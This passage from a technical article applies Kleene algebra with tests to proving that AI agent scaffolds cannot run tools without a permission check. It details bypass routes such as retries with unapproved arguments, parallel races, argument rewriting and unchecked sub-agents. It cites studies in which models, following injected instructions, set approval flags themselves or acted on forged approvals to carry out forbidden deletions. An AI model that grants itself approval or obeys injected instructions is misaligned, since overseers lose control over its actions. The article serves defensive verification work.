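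If the number of tests counts as part of the input, the new algorithm in theory needs only polynomial memory, while the original GKAT algorithm and Pous's diagrams may both need exponential memory. But the new algorithm works only for GKAT and CF-GKAT, while Pous's covers all of KAT.

### How fast it is in practice

Zhang and colleagues implemented their method in Rust, using either a SAT solver (MiniSAT) or a decision diagram library (CUDD). They tested it on a laptop, with limits of 1,000 seconds and 8 gigabytes of memory.

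In their first experiment, they used the equational rules of GKAT to generate random pairs of equal programs. They varied the sizes of the programs and conditions, and averaged the results over 100 pairs for each setting. The new tool was orders of magnitude faster than SymKAT, Pous's implementation of the decision diagrams, and used far less memory. SymKAT exceeded the limits on some of the larger sets, and an earlier tool for CF-GKAT completed none of them. As the conditions grew, running times became erratic for the versions based on decision diagrams but stayed more stable for those with MiniSAT.

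Since all of these pairs were equal, the experiment does not measure how much time the new method saves by stopping early. SymKAT also solves a more general problem, so the comparison does not help with equations that contain free choice.

The second experiment used real control flow from 237 functions in GNU Coreutils. As in the earlier CF-GKAT experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced every command and condition with a dummy call. They compiled the result and then ran it through Ghidra, which reconstructs readable source code from a compiled program. After some manual cleanup, they compared the decompiled program with the original. The new tool checked almost all the functions in about 7 seconds, with less than 100 megabytes of memory. The earlier tool was much slower, and it failed on some functions because it ran out of time or memory or didn't support commands such as "continue".

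One function, `copy_internal`, did not match its decompiled version. It has 1,195 lines, or 559 after the replacement. Because each check was fast, Zhang and colleagues could repeatedly shorten the program until they had a minimal example, which they reported to Ghidra's developers. The developers confirmed the bug and fixed it a month later, with about 100 lines of changes. This is good evidence that the method finds real errors in control flow, especially since the experiment was not designed to look for bugs.

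Using this software on an agent scaffold would cause trouble because its front end, which prepares the C code, gives every condition a new test, even if the same condition appears twice. This is sensible for C, where evaluating a condition can change its value, but the proof for a scaffold often depends on two conditions being the same. If the code's own test for an approval became g₁ instead of g, the annotated branch g₁ g x would no longer equal g₁ x, and the tool would report a bypass that doesn't exist. The front end must therefore use the same symbol wherever the code reads the approval, provided that reading it changes nothing.

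The tool also handles indicator variables one value at a time rather than symbolically. If a translation tracks six permission modes and three classes of tool call, each point in the program may become 18 states. This made little difference for Ghidra, whose output seldom contains such variables.

### Which tool to use

Any of these algorithms is fast enough for a scaffold with a few tests, so the choice depends on the kind of proof needed and the form of the equation.

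For a machine-checked proof, the obvious choice is Pous's library for Coq (now called Rocq). Its command `kat` proves any equation that follows from the axioms. Pous proved in Coq that the decision procedure is correct, because the procedure doesn't produce a certificate that Coq could easily check afterwards. Coq runs the procedure itself, so nobody has to trust a separate tool. The library also accepts assumptions of the form r = 0. It is not built for speed. For example, it stores the recorded pairs in unordered lists.

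SymKAT is better for exploring a scaffold whose expression uses free choice, or for checking an inclusion e ≤ P. Pous's method can also shorten a counterexample by leaving out irrelevant tests, which makes a long run much easier to read.

The Rust tool is the best option for large programs, especially those with gotos and early exits. As always in GKAT, it takes the annotated expression instead of the inclusion, with assumptions written as assertions.

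None of these tools understands what a test means. If a rule limits an agent to 20 emails per run, the scaffold needs a counter, and KAT treats "n > 20" and "n > 19" as unrelated symbols. Beckett, Campell and Greenberg (2017), in *Kleene Algebra Modulo Theories*, offer a framework for such cases. The user defines the actions and tests and explains how to move each test from after an action to before it, which the paper calls pushback. For the email counter, the rule would be

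(n := n + 1)(n > 20) = (n > 19)(n := n + 1).

The framework derives a decision procedure from rules like this, provided that moving a test never produces a larger one and that a computer can decide which combinations of tests are possible. Beckett and colleagues provide an OCaml implementation and several theories, including ones for increasing numbers, sets and maps.

Sets would be useful for approvals that last for the rest of a run. The scaffold could keep a set of approved tools, with an action that adds a tool and a test for whether the set contains the email tool. To move this test before the action, we replace it with the condition that the added tool is the email tool or the set already contains the email tool. Another of the theories has tests about earlier states of the program, which could express that an approval was in force earlier.

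All four tools come from academic research, described in papers from 2013, 2014, 2026 and 2017 respectively. Anyone planning to depend on one should first check its repository for recent changes and confirm that it still compiles. For their comparison, Zhang and colleagues had to use a version of SymKAT patched to handle more tests.

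## Reading the answer: real bypasses, false alarms and empty passes

Someone still has to interpret the decision procedure's answer. A counterexample may be a false alarm because the real scaffold cannot perform that run. Two expressions can also be equal for a bad reason, for example because neither has any runs.

### A retry with new arguments

Tool calls sometimes fail because the model got an argument wrong, such as a file name. Suppose a developer adds an inner loop that shows the model the error, asks for a corrected call and executes it. The test f holds when the call is to be retried:

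```
def run_agent(conversation):
    reply = call_model(conversation)              # m
    while has_tool_call(reply):                   # c
        check_permission(reply)                   # k
        if approved(reply):                       # g
            result = run_tool(reply)              # x
            while should_retry(result):           # f
                conversation.append(result)
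                reply = call_model(conversation)  # m
                result = run_tool(reply)          # x
        else:
            result = refusal_notice(reply)        # d
        conversation.append(result)
        reply = call_model(conversation)          # m
    return reply
```

The scaffold e and its annotated version e′ are

- e = m (c k (g x (f m x)* ¬f + ¬g d) m)* ¬c
- e′ = m (c k (g g x (f m g x)* ¬f + ¬g d) m)* ¬c

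To compare them, let L be the part of e after the first m, and let R = (f m x)* ¬f m L, which is what remains after any execution of the tool. L′ and R′ are the same with g before each x. The algorithm then finds this path:

| Test that must hold | Next step | Remainder of e | Remainder of e′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | m | L | L′ |
| c | k | (g x (f m x)* ¬f + ¬g d) m L | (g g x (f m g x)* ¬f + ¬g d) m L′ |
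| g | x | R | R′ |
| f | m | x R | g x R′ |
| ¬g | x | R | 0 |
| ¬f | m | L | 0 |
| ¬c | stop | accepts | does not accept |

The first two columns spell out the counterexample, m c k g x f m ¬g x ¬f m ¬c. It lists only the tests that matter, and the others can have either value. Reading it back into the code gives a story like this:

1. The model proposes deleting the file "draft" (m c).
2. The check approves the deletion (k g).
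3. The tool fails because no file has that name (x f).
4. The model proposes deleting the folder "drafts" instead, which nobody has approved (m ¬g).
5. The tool deletes the folder (x ¬f).
6. The model tells the user that it has finished (m ¬c).

This run is a real bypass because the code can perform every step in it. The code doesn't check the new proposal between the second m and the second x. The run also doesn't specify whether c is true after the second m. If the reply from that m contains no tool call, the scaffold passes ordinary text to `run_tool`, which is a separate bug.

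The equation would hold if an approval stayed valid after both an execution and a new proposal, that is, if g x ¬g = 0 and g m ¬g = 0. OpenAI's option to keep a tool approved for the rest of a run comes close to this, but it covers only that tool. The model may propose a different tool when it retries, so g m ¬g = 0 would be false.

### Repeating the same call

A retry can also repeat the call unchanged, which suits timeouts and other temporary failures. LangChain's *toolRetryMiddleware*, a component from a library for building agents, does this automatically for failed tool calls. The expression loses the inner m:

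m (c k (g x (f x)* ¬f + ¬g d) m)* ¬c

Whether this scaffold passes depends on how long an approval lasts. If approvals last, we assume g x ¬g = 0, or equivalently g x = g x g. The equation then holds because the extra tests in the retry loop are redundant, so g x (f x)* = g x (f g x)*. We write y for the right side.

1. Since g ≤ 1, y is at most the left side.
2. Every run of y ends with an execution that began with an approval in force. By the assumption, the approval is still in force afterwards, so y = y g.
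3. Tests commute, so y f x = y g f x = y f g x. This is at most y, because y already allows any number of rounds of f g x.
4. Also g x ≤ y, so g x + y f x ≤ y. By the last star law, g x (f x)* ≤ y.

With single-use approvals we assume x g = 0 instead. Then x f g x = x g f x = 0, so the annotated retry loop never runs and g x (f g x)* reduces to g x. The annotated scaffold therefore equals one that never retries. The original can retry, so it allows the run m c k g x f ¬g x ¬f m ¬c, in which one approval leads to two executions.

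The right choice depends on what repeating the call can do. Reading a file twice is harmless, but if a payment went through before the timeout, the retry may pay again. The assumption x g = 0 must also hold for the record that the code reads. If the record stays set after an execution, the assumption fails, and we should use the inclusion e ≤ P with the single-use automaton, which returns to "no approval" after each x whatever the record contains.

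The position of the check in the loop matters too. LangChain's human approval component acts after the model replies and before the tools run. Retrying only the tool doesn't produce a new reply, so the retry presumably relies on the original approval. Anyone translating the loop should confirm this in the code, since the approval and retry components may interact.

### A single gateway for tool calls

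The simplest repair for the first retry is to delete the inner loop. The outer loop already shows the model every result and checks its next proposal. If the developer wants a separate loop, perhaps with its own limit on attempts, the check and the execution should go into one function that both loops call:

```
def gated_call(reply):
    check_permission(reply)           # k
    if approved(reply):               # g
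        return run_tool(reply)        # x
    return refusal_notice(reply)      # d
```

Its expression is T = k (g x + ¬g d), and the repaired scaffold is

m (c T (f m T)* ¬f m)* ¬c.

This scaffold passes without any assumptions, and so does every other scaffold that confines x to T. The general lemma is as follows:

*Let S be an expression that combines T, tests and actions other than x by sequence, choice and star. Then S equals its annotated version.*

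The annotation changes S only inside the copies of T, where g x becomes g g x. Since gg = g, each annotated copy still equals T, so the whole annotated expression equals S.

The lemma holds for any number of loops, retries and subordinate agents. Because k comes directly before the test g and the execution, the security automaton enters "approved" just before each x. S ≤ P therefore holds as well, even with single-use approvals, which is more than the annotated equation alone usually establishes. The scaffold that skips the check when an approval already exists doesn't have this form, because its body, (g + ¬g k)(g x + ¬g d), contains an x outside T.

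The lemma applies only if control enters T at the top. If a label sits between g and x, a goto can jump past the check into T, as in the earlier retry that started directly at x.

Some libraries already have a suitable place for the gateway. *Announcing Genkit Middleware* describes hooks at three layers of the agent loop in Genkit, Google's library for AI applications. Hooks in the tool layer run once per tool execution, and Google lists human approval among their typical uses. A check at this layer is in the position of k in T. By contrast, a check that runs after each model reply protects every execution only if the scaffold never executes a tool twice on the same reply, or if repeating an approved call is acceptable.

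### Telling a missing assumption from a bug

Without the assumption k¬g = 0, the scaffold whose check raises an exception on refusal, m (c k x m)* ¬c, gave the counterexample m c k ¬g x m ¬c. For the following code, this is a false alarm:

```
def require_permission(reply):
    if not policy_allows(reply):
        raise PermissionDenied
    record_approval(reply)
```

The function can return normally only after it has recorded an approval. Now consider a version that handles a missing policy file:

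```
def require_permission(reply):
    try:
        allowed = policy_allows(reply)
    except FileNotFoundError:
        log("no policy file")
        return
    if not allowed:
        raise PermissionDenied
    record_approval(reply)
```

If the file is missing, this function returns without recording anything, and the scaffold executes the call. The expression and the counterexample are the same as before, but this time the bypass is real. No further calculation can distinguish the two cases, because the difference lies inside k, which the algebra treats as a single symbol. We have to go back to the code:

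1. Find the first x in the run with ¬g directly before it.
2. Go back to the last action that should have granted the approval or could have cancelled it. Here that is k. In the retry with new arguments, it was the second m.
3. Read the code for this action, including its error handling, and ask whether it can produce the test values in the run.
4. If it can't, add an assumption that excludes the step and run the procedure again.
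5. If it can, try to reproduce the run.

The assumption in step 4 should exclude no more than the code justifies. For the second version of the check, k¬g = 0 is false, but b k¬g = 0 is true if b means that the policy file exists and nothing removes it during the check. With this weaker assumption, the procedure still finds the bypass.

Step 5 is often easy. Since the expression allows any output from m, a test can replace the model with a stub that returns the proposals in the run. The test must also create the failures in the run, such as a missing file. If the tool then runs without an approval, the bug is real. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the test may have missed the right conditions.

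Sometimes the code can perform each step of a run but not the whole run. If a scaffold allows at most two retries, every step in a run with three retries is still possible, because f may be true after any x, so an assumption about one action cannot exclude the run. To exclude it, the translation needs an indicator variable that counts the retries, which is possible because the count has only a few values.

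Software can suggest assumptions, but some may be dangerous. *Specification and Inference of Trace Refinement Relations* (Antonopoulos, Koskinen and Le, 2019) presents Knotical, a tool that compares two versions of a program. Knotical translates both into KAT and uses SymKAT to find a run that only one version has. It then tries restricting the comparison to certain runs. If that isn't enough, it adds assumptions that equate similar events or treat unimportant ones, such as logging, as doing nothing.

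Antonopoulos and colleagues give an example in which the newer version of a web server has an extra authorization check. They relate the two versions by considering only runs in which authorization succeeds and then ignoring the check. This is a sensible way to describe how a program has changed, but in a proof about permissions it would assume what we want to verify. An assumption that makes the equation hold still needs to be justified by the code.

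### Loops that never finish

The opposite error is harder to notice, because the procedure reports success and there is no run to inspect. Consider an agent that runs as a service:

```
while True:
    reply = call_model(next_message())    # m
    run_tool(reply)                       # x
```

This program executes every proposal without a check. Its expression is (m x)* 0, the annotated expression is (m g x)* 0, and both equal 0, so the equation holds.

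Adding a branch where the process may stop, as described earlier, helps only if someone notices the endless loop, which is difficult when only part of the scaffold never finishes. Suppose an error handler enters an endless loop that keeps executing a tool without a permission check. Only the handler's branch equals 0, so the bypass disappears from the model while the rest of the scaffold looks normal.

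The cause is the law p0 = 0. *Guarded Kleene Algebra with Tests: Coequations, Coinduction, and Completeness* (Schmid, Kappé and colleagues, 2021) studies GKAT without this law. It distinguishes computation schemata, which are meaningful only if they halt successfully, from process schemata, which do meaningful work even if they never halt. A service is a process in this sense. Schmid and colleagues prove that the remaining axioms are complete for a semantics that also records what a program does in runs that never succeed.

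Under the resulting infinite-trace equivalence, "while true do x" and "while true do {assert g; x}" differ at the first step, because if g is false, the first program executes the tool and the second rejects. The algorithm by Zhang and colleagues decides this equivalence if it treats no state as dead. They proved that variant correct but did not include it in their experiments. The gateway lemma still holds, since gg = g doesn't depend on p0 = 0.

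This remedy is limited to GKAT and its extensions. For full KAT, we can turn unfinished runs into finished ones by comparing the beginnings of runs. That is enough for our requirement, because it is a safety property and every violation shows up in some finite beginning. The following rules construct an expression Pre(e) for the beginnings of e:

| Expression | Its beginnings |
|---|---|
| action p | Pre(p) = 1 + p |
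| test b | Pre(b) = 1 |
| sequence | Pre(ef) = Pre(e) + e Pre(f) |
| choice | Pre(e + f) = Pre(e) + Pre(f) |
| repetition | Pre(e*) = e* Pre(e) |

A beginning of an action is either 1, if the action hasn't happened yet, or the action itself, if it has finished. The beginning of a test is 1, because a run may reach the test without passing it. A beginning of ef is either a beginning of e or a complete run of e followed by a beginning of f. A beginning of e* is zero or more complete runs of e followed by a beginning of another.

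The program "while true do x" is x* 0, and its beginnings are

Pre(x* 0) = Pre(x*) + x* Pre(0) = x* (1 + x) + x* = x*.

For the annotated program (g x)* 0, we first need Pre(g x) = 1 + g (1 + x) = 1 + g x, where g disappears because g ≤ 1. Then

Pre((g x)* 0) = (g x)* (1 + g x) + (g x)* = (g x)*.

The two results differ because the run ¬g x ¬g belongs to x* but not to (g x)*, so the procedure now reports the unguarded call. A service that uses the gateway still passes, because T and its annotated version both have the beginnings 1 + k + T.

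We have to apply the rules before simplifying the expression. Although x0 = 0, the beginnings of x0 are 1 + x and those of 0 are just 1, so replacing x0 with 0 first loses the call again.

Pre(e) is an ordinary KAT expression, so the same tools can compare it, and we can add the term uru for assumptions as before. The inclusion to check becomes Pre(e) ≤ P, where P is unchanged because every beginning of a permitted run is itself permitted. The rule for sequences copies e, so in the worst case the size of Pre(e) grows with the square of the size of e.

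Some algebras describe endless repetition directly. *Algebraic Notions of Termination* (2010) defines the divergence of an action as a test that is true in exactly the states from which the action can repeat forever. This test could locate endless loops, but the decision procedures for KAT don't support it.

Loops without a proper exit do occur in agents. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in 6,549 Python projects on GitHub that use any of eight agent frameworks. Its analyser translates each project into a common representation and builds a graph that includes the paths hidden inside the frameworks, such as the step from a tool's result back to the model. It then searches the graph for cycles that keep calling models or tools, or keep adding to the agent's state, without an effective limit.

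The analyser found 340 candidates, which a language model narrowed to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, 17 of which were retries without a limit. These figures are a lower bound, because the analyser missed seven failures that were found in a review of what two other methods had reported.

Most of these loops would not equal 0 in KAT. For example, a "while True" loop in an NVIDIA virtual assistant asks the model again whenever its reply is empty and returns once the reply is usable. Since m may produce a usable reply at any time, the expression includes runs that finish. Hou and colleagues list a missing exit among the causes of 23 failures. These come closest to equalling 0, but even some of them may end in another way, such as through an uncaught exception.

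### Testing a successful proof

Assumptions can also remove the runs that matter. If someone assumes both x g = 0 (single-use approvals) and g x ¬g = 0 (lasting ones), then g x = g x g + g x ¬g = 0, so no approved call can ever run. The whole branch that begins with g x then disappears from both sides, so the retry with new arguments passes even though it is a real bypass. The scaffold still has runs in which the check refuses every call, so its expression doesn't equal 0.

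Empty passes are a long-known problem in other fields of verification. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example of a rule that every request must receive an acknowledgment, which a system satisfies if it never produces a request. They cite IBM researchers who reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed this way when they first verified a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. We can infer little about agent scaffolds from this figure, but it is a good reason to distrust a first success.

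Contradictory assumptions cause similar trouble in software. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, describe a search function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier assumes that the function returns a position strictly between two bounds. No such position exists when a program calls the function with the bounds 0 and 1, so Dafny proves that an element of the list 42, 43 equals 45. Their analysis also exposed a contradiction in the axioms that Dafny generates. This contradiction accounted for 69 of the 301 warnings in one code base, and Dafny's developers have since fixed it.

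The usual defence is to change the input and see whether the result changes. Kupferman (2006), in *Sanity checks in formal verification*, observes that the two leading kinds of check both work this way, one by altering the specification and the other by altering the system. For KAT, three tests are useful:

- **Is the expression 0?** With an assumption r = 0, the theorem that Hardin credits to Cohen turns this question into whether e + uru = uru. If the equation holds, no finished run satisfies the assumption.
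- **Does each tool call matter?** Replace one x with 0 and compare the result with the original scaffold under the same assumptions. If they are equal, no finished run reaches that x. Several verifiers offer a similar "smoke test", which inserts the statement "assert false" at various points and warns if it can be proved.
- **Does a planted bug fail?** Delete the test g in front of one x in the scaffold, then repeat the annotation and the comparison. The equation should no longer hold.

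These tests catch different faults:

| Fault | Is the expression 0? | Replace x with 0 | Delete the test g |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole scaffold is an endless loop | found | found | found |
| one branch with a tool call never finishes | missed | found | found |
| approvals are both single-use and lasting | missed | found | missed |
| the annotation overlooked an x | missed | missed | found |
| someone assumed the requirement itself, ¬g x = 0 | missed | missed | found |

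In the third row, deleting g lets the tool run without an approval. The contradictory assumptions exclude only approved calls, so the equation still fails, as it should, and this test doesn't reveal the contradiction. Planting a different bug, such as an unchecked call after an approved one, would reveal it.

The second and third tests need one comparison for each x. In large programs, this approach can produce too many warnings. On one code base, Tomb and Joshi got 2,897 warnings from smoke tests, too many for developers to review, and 78 from their own method. But a scaffold usually has only a few places that execute tools, and only one if it uses a single gateway.

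None of the three tests can detect an assumption that is false but consistent with the others. For instance, if a scaffold never clears its approvals, the assumption m g = 0 is false, but the scaffold may still pass every test in the table.

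## What the proof assumes about the real code

A proved equation is a fact about two expressions. It applies to a running agent only if the code behaves as the expression and its assumptions describe. If the code behaves differently, the equation still holds and the decision procedure cannot detect the mismatch, so we have to find it another way, such as by checking logs or running tests.

### Tools missing from the expression

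If the translator overlooks a tool call, the expression has no x for it. The call becomes part of some other action, such as the one that loads a plugin, so the comparison cannot reveal it. Planting a bug does not reveal the omission either, because that test starts from the x's already in the expression.

Automated searches can miss many tools. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to extract tools from the source code of servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They then had two language models list every tool in 40 randomly chosen repositories. The lists contained 319 destructive tools, which can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The program had missed 131 of them entirely, often because developers had registered them through a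 framework's wrapper or generated them from a table.

A scaffold with a single execution function is easier to search than a thousand servers, but the same indirection can hide a second caller. It is safer to work backwards, listing every place where the process can write a file, open a connection or start another program, and tracing each one to an x or to a reason why it needs no approval. Developers can also give the credentials for outside services only to the gateway, so that a forgotten route produces an error instead of bypassing the permission check. During testing, a record kept outside the scaffold, such as the mail provider's list of sent messages, should match the gateway's log.

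### Tools that can do the work of other tools

The scaffold that lets reads through without approval had the loop body w k (g x + ¬g d) + ¬w o, where w means that the pending call writes. Suppose its developer classifies a shell tool as read-only because the agent mostly uses it to list files and run tests, but the tool can also delete files or send data over the network. When it does, the action o performs a write without a permission check, and the equation still holds.

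*Metis* (2026), which describes a system for checking tool calls at run time, cites a study of Claude Code showing that equivalent effects can go through tools with different checks. A gate therefore has to report which effects it covers.

Classifying shell commands by their text is unreliable because many different commands can have the same effect, and a list of forbidden commands can easily miss some of them. *Agentao* (2026), an agent runtime, answers a refused call with a message telling the model not to attempt the same action by other means. This may reduce repeated attempts, but it only works if the model follows the instruction, and the proof by design assumes nothing about the model.

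The classification should reflect the most a tool can do. If w is true for every shell command, each command needs an approval. If that causes too many prompts, commands can run in a sandbox without network access or write permission, so that they can only read. The proof then assumes that the sandbox enforces those limits. Approving a script can still allow many changes at once, since a single x may start a program that deletes a thousand files.

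### Calls that change after the check

Nothing in the algebra says that the tool receives the same arguments that the check examined.

Suppose a hook h rewrites the arguments after the check, so that the approved branch is g h x and its annotated version is g h g x. A developer who sees that the code for h never touches the approval record might assume g h ¬g = 0. That assumption makes the two branches equal, so the procedure misses the bypass, even though the approval was for the original arguments. The correct assumption is h g = 0, because rewriting the arguments cancels the approval, just as a new proposal does. With this assumption, the procedure reports the bypass.

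The outside world can also change while the arguments stay the same. For example, a check may approve deleting a file, and another process may then put a different file at that path before the tool runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The scaffold performs no action when the file is swapped, so the expression has no symbol for the swap. Language-model agents lengthen the interval between check and use, because an agent may inspect something with one tool and act on it with another several model calls later.

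*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes a monitor for such cases. A language model labels the pairs of tools that could form a vulnerable check and use, and a finite automaton watches for these pairs, halts the call and alerts the user. Another measure fuses a vulnerable pair into a single tool, which removes the interval between check and use. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), these measures combined with prompt rewriting reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks.

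*Agenra* prevents changes to the arguments. The agent refers to stored values that nothing can modify, and each approval covers one stored value, so if the agent recomputes a summary, the old approval doesn't apply even if the text is identical. For files and web pages, which the scaffold doesn't control, the tool has to act on the same object that the check examined, for example by opening the file once and using the open file for both the check and the action.

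### Parallel calls

A KAT expression describes steps that run one at a time. If a model requests two calls at once and the scaffold runs them in parallel, their steps can interleave in ways the expression doesn't cover.

Give the first call the actions k₁ and x₁ and the second k₂ and x₂, and let both use the same approval record g. Each call goes through the gateway and would pass the proof by itself. But the following can happen:

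1. The check refuses the second call, so g is false (k₂ ¬g).
2. The check approves the first call, so g is true (k₁ g).
3. The first call reads g and runs (x₁).
4. The second call reads g, finds it true, and runs too (x₂).

The scaffold has executed a call that the check refused. In the sequential expression, the second call reads g immediately after k₂, so this run doesn't occur. Testing may also miss the fault because it depends on timing.

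The formal results in *Agenra* assume one tool call at a time. *Agentao* finishes its permission checks before running independent tools in parallel, but it runs calls to the same tool instance one at a time. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) considers parallel reads relatively safe but warns that parallel writes can cause race conditions.

The simplest repair is a lock around the whole gateway, which makes the sequential expression accurate again. Otherwise, each call needs its own single-use approval record, which the scaffold must read and use up in one atomic step. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested single-use tokens for tool calls, and all 452 attempts to reuse one failed. Those attempts came immediately after the first use and within one process, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when two processes present the same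 token at the same moment.

We can also write out the interleavings as a sum. Two calls with three steps each (check, read the approval, execute) have 20 possible orders, but three calls have 1,680.

### Sub-agents and recursion

Many scaffolds let the model start a sub-agent as if it were a tool, and the sub-agent may run the same function as its parent. Let s be the test that the pending call starts a sub-agent, and let T = k (g x + ¬g d) be the gateway. The whole scaffold A then satisfies

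A = m (c (s k (g A + ¬g d) + ¬s T) m)* ¬c,

with A on both sides. No KAT expression has exactly the runs of this program. Suppose that n agents in a row each start another, and the last one answers immediately. Each waiting agent then calls its model once more and answers as well, which makes n + 1 answers. A regular expression has only a fixed amount of memory, so it cannot match the number of answers to the number of starts for every n.

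Kleene algebra with tests can describe nested agents up to a fixed depth. Let A₀ be 0, and let each Aₙ₊₁ be the right side of the equation for A, with Aₙ substituted for A. Then Aₙ contains every finished run in which agents nest at most n deep, counting the main agent as one level. If the code enforces this limit, Aₙ is exact. It also stays small, because each level adds only one copy of the loop.

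With a single gateway, we can extend the result past the bound to finished runs of any depth. Every x in Aₙ is inside T, so the gateway lemma shows that Aₙ equals its annotated version for every n. Each finished run has a finite depth, so it belongs to one of these expressions and contains no bypass. We argue this last step by hand because the decision procedure can check only one depth at a time.

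The argument fails if the sub-agent is a separate program with its own tools and credentials, because approving its start then amounts to approving everything it does. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) simulated 2,000 random delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent that held its parent's full credential could reach all 8,100. When a broker narrowed the credential at each hand-over, the sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions. The ratio depends on the size of the environment, since an inherited credential reaches more actions as the environment grows, while a narrowed one stays within the task. A sub-agent must therefore either call the parent's gateway or have its own gateway and proof.

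### Tools that change during a run

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an MCP server can add, remove or modify tools during a session by notifying the client, which fetches the new list. If all tools go through the gateway, the proof already covers a new one, because x stands for any tool. The danger is that facts the scaffold attaches to a tool's name, such as its classification as a reader or an approval for the rest of the run, may be false after the change.

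Two studies of the public MCP registry give an idea of how often servers change:

- Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, analysed 8,900 servers with more than one published version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or endpoints, and 40.6% had done so silently, keeping the same identifiers. Under an unchanged name, 370 had redirected their endpoint to a different host.
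- Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers for 89 days. About 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and three quarters of the servers observed at least ten times never changed.

The first figures are higher partly because Kraishan counted changes over a server's whole history and excluded servers with only one version. Neither study observed the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't store their definitions.

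For announced changes, the translation needs an action for fetching the new list, after which the code should cancel approvals and classify the tools again. Unannounced changes are harder to handle. A scaffold can store a hash of each tool's definition and refuse the call if the definition no longer matches, but a server may change what a tool does without changing its definition. *ProbeID* (2026) tests a tool's behaviour at the time of use. In an experiment with 16 tasks in which a trusted tool later turned bad, this testing reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

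### Checks that do less than assumed

The proof for the scaffold whose check raises an exception on refusal assumes k¬g = 0, which means that the check returns normally only if it has approved the call. Real code often violates this assumption by returning normally, without approval, when it cannot complete the check.

An MCP server can request the user's confirmation for a call, but only the host, the application the user works in, can display the request. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that request confirmation by default before a destructive action. If the host cannot relay the request, 38 of them block the action, 30 go ahead, and 100 accept a confirmation flag that the model can set. So for the last two groups, 130 tools in total, a completed check does not mean that anyone approved the action.

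Models readily set approval flags that they have access to. In one experiment, a tool's output contained an injected instruction to delete a second item but didn't mention the flag. The models attempted this deletion in 169 runs and succeeded in 127 by setting the flag themselves. Such a flag also violates the assumption that only the check grants approval, because the model call m can make g true.

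An approval the scaffold keeps in the conversation has the same weakness. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* placed a forged record in the model's context. Three of four models then attempted the forbidden call in at least 99.4% of trials, while the fourth never did. A separate layer that required a valid token blocked every attempt. The assumption about m therefore holds only if the approval record is stored where the model cannot write.

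An ordinary programming error in the gate can also let a forbidden call through. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports one in an early version of the author's own gate. The gate refused payments above a ceiling, but it accepted the special value "not a number", which is never greater than anything. The repaired gate allows an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the ceiling, and refuses the payment if any error occurs.

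Rules can also be defective before they reach the check. The compiler in *NOMOS* found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules from an airline's policy and 7 of 53 from a retailer's, and it repaired or rejected those rules. These figures show how many defective rules such a step has to catch, not how many reach users.

With the gateway, the proof needs no assumption about how k returns. The developer still needs a separate proof that k sets g correctly, or tests that make the check fail in every way they can think of.

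### What audits of agent software found

Many scaffolds have no permission check for a proof to cover. Mellafe Zuvic examined specific versions of the public source code of LangChain with its companion LangGraph, the agent library LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for connecting agents to payments. By default, none of the three checks the concrete argument values after the model emits a call and refuses the call if the check fails.

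All three restrict which tools the model can choose. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually validates the form of the input, and runs the tool. Developers who want a human approval step have to add it themselves. Stripe's toolkit limits the permitted actions and the scope of the key, then forwards the amount and customer that the model supplied. In a demonstration with a mock merchant, LangChain's normal dispatch carried out an unauthorized change to the payout account. The audit covers only public code, so Stripe's remote service may have further checks. The audit does not claim a specific vulnerability in any of the products.

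Without a permission check, the example loop becomes m (c x m)* ¬c, and the proof fails at the first x. A more dangerous mistake would be to use "the requested tool exists" as the test g, because the equation would then hold without showing that the agent had permission to call the tool.

Dantuluri and Sundi checked whether four frameworks, by default, confine an agent whose output an attacker controls. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorization specification. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements. MCP fully met the requirement for short-lived credentials and partly met five others, but it does not narrow authority at each hand-over. Dantuluri and Sundi chose the requirements themselves and work for a company that sells software for confining agents, but their result for LangGraph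 agrees with that of Mellafe Zuvic, who read its code.

In a broader survey, Yao and colleagues had an AI coding agent trace the path of an ordinary tool call through 41 popular open-source applications and development kits. A second agent independently retraced 20 of them and reached the same result each time. By default, 32 of the 41 had no approval step, including all 16 development kits. The sample was hand-picked, however, and developers who use the kits may add a check.

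Agents have security problems other than missing checks. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. They used the 229 advisories published before April 2026 to write detection rules for the code-scanning tools Semgrep and CodeQL, then tested the rules on the 217 later ones. The new rules raised Semgrep's detection rate from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%.

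The rates varied by class of flaw, here for all 446 advisories:

| Class of flaw | Advisories | Semgrep with new rules | CodeQL with new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| authorization bypass | 77 | 58.4% | 80.5% |
| missing authorization | 18 | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| change between check and use | 10 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| incomplete list of forbidden items | 16 | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| no check of who owns a resource | 10 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
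| exposure of sensitive information | 10 | 40.0% | 80.0% |

These rates are based on a lenient standard, which counted a flaw as detected if the tool reported anything in a file that the repair later changed. On the current code, the two tools produced more than 7,000 findings. A reviewer examined 50 of them and found only 6 correct.

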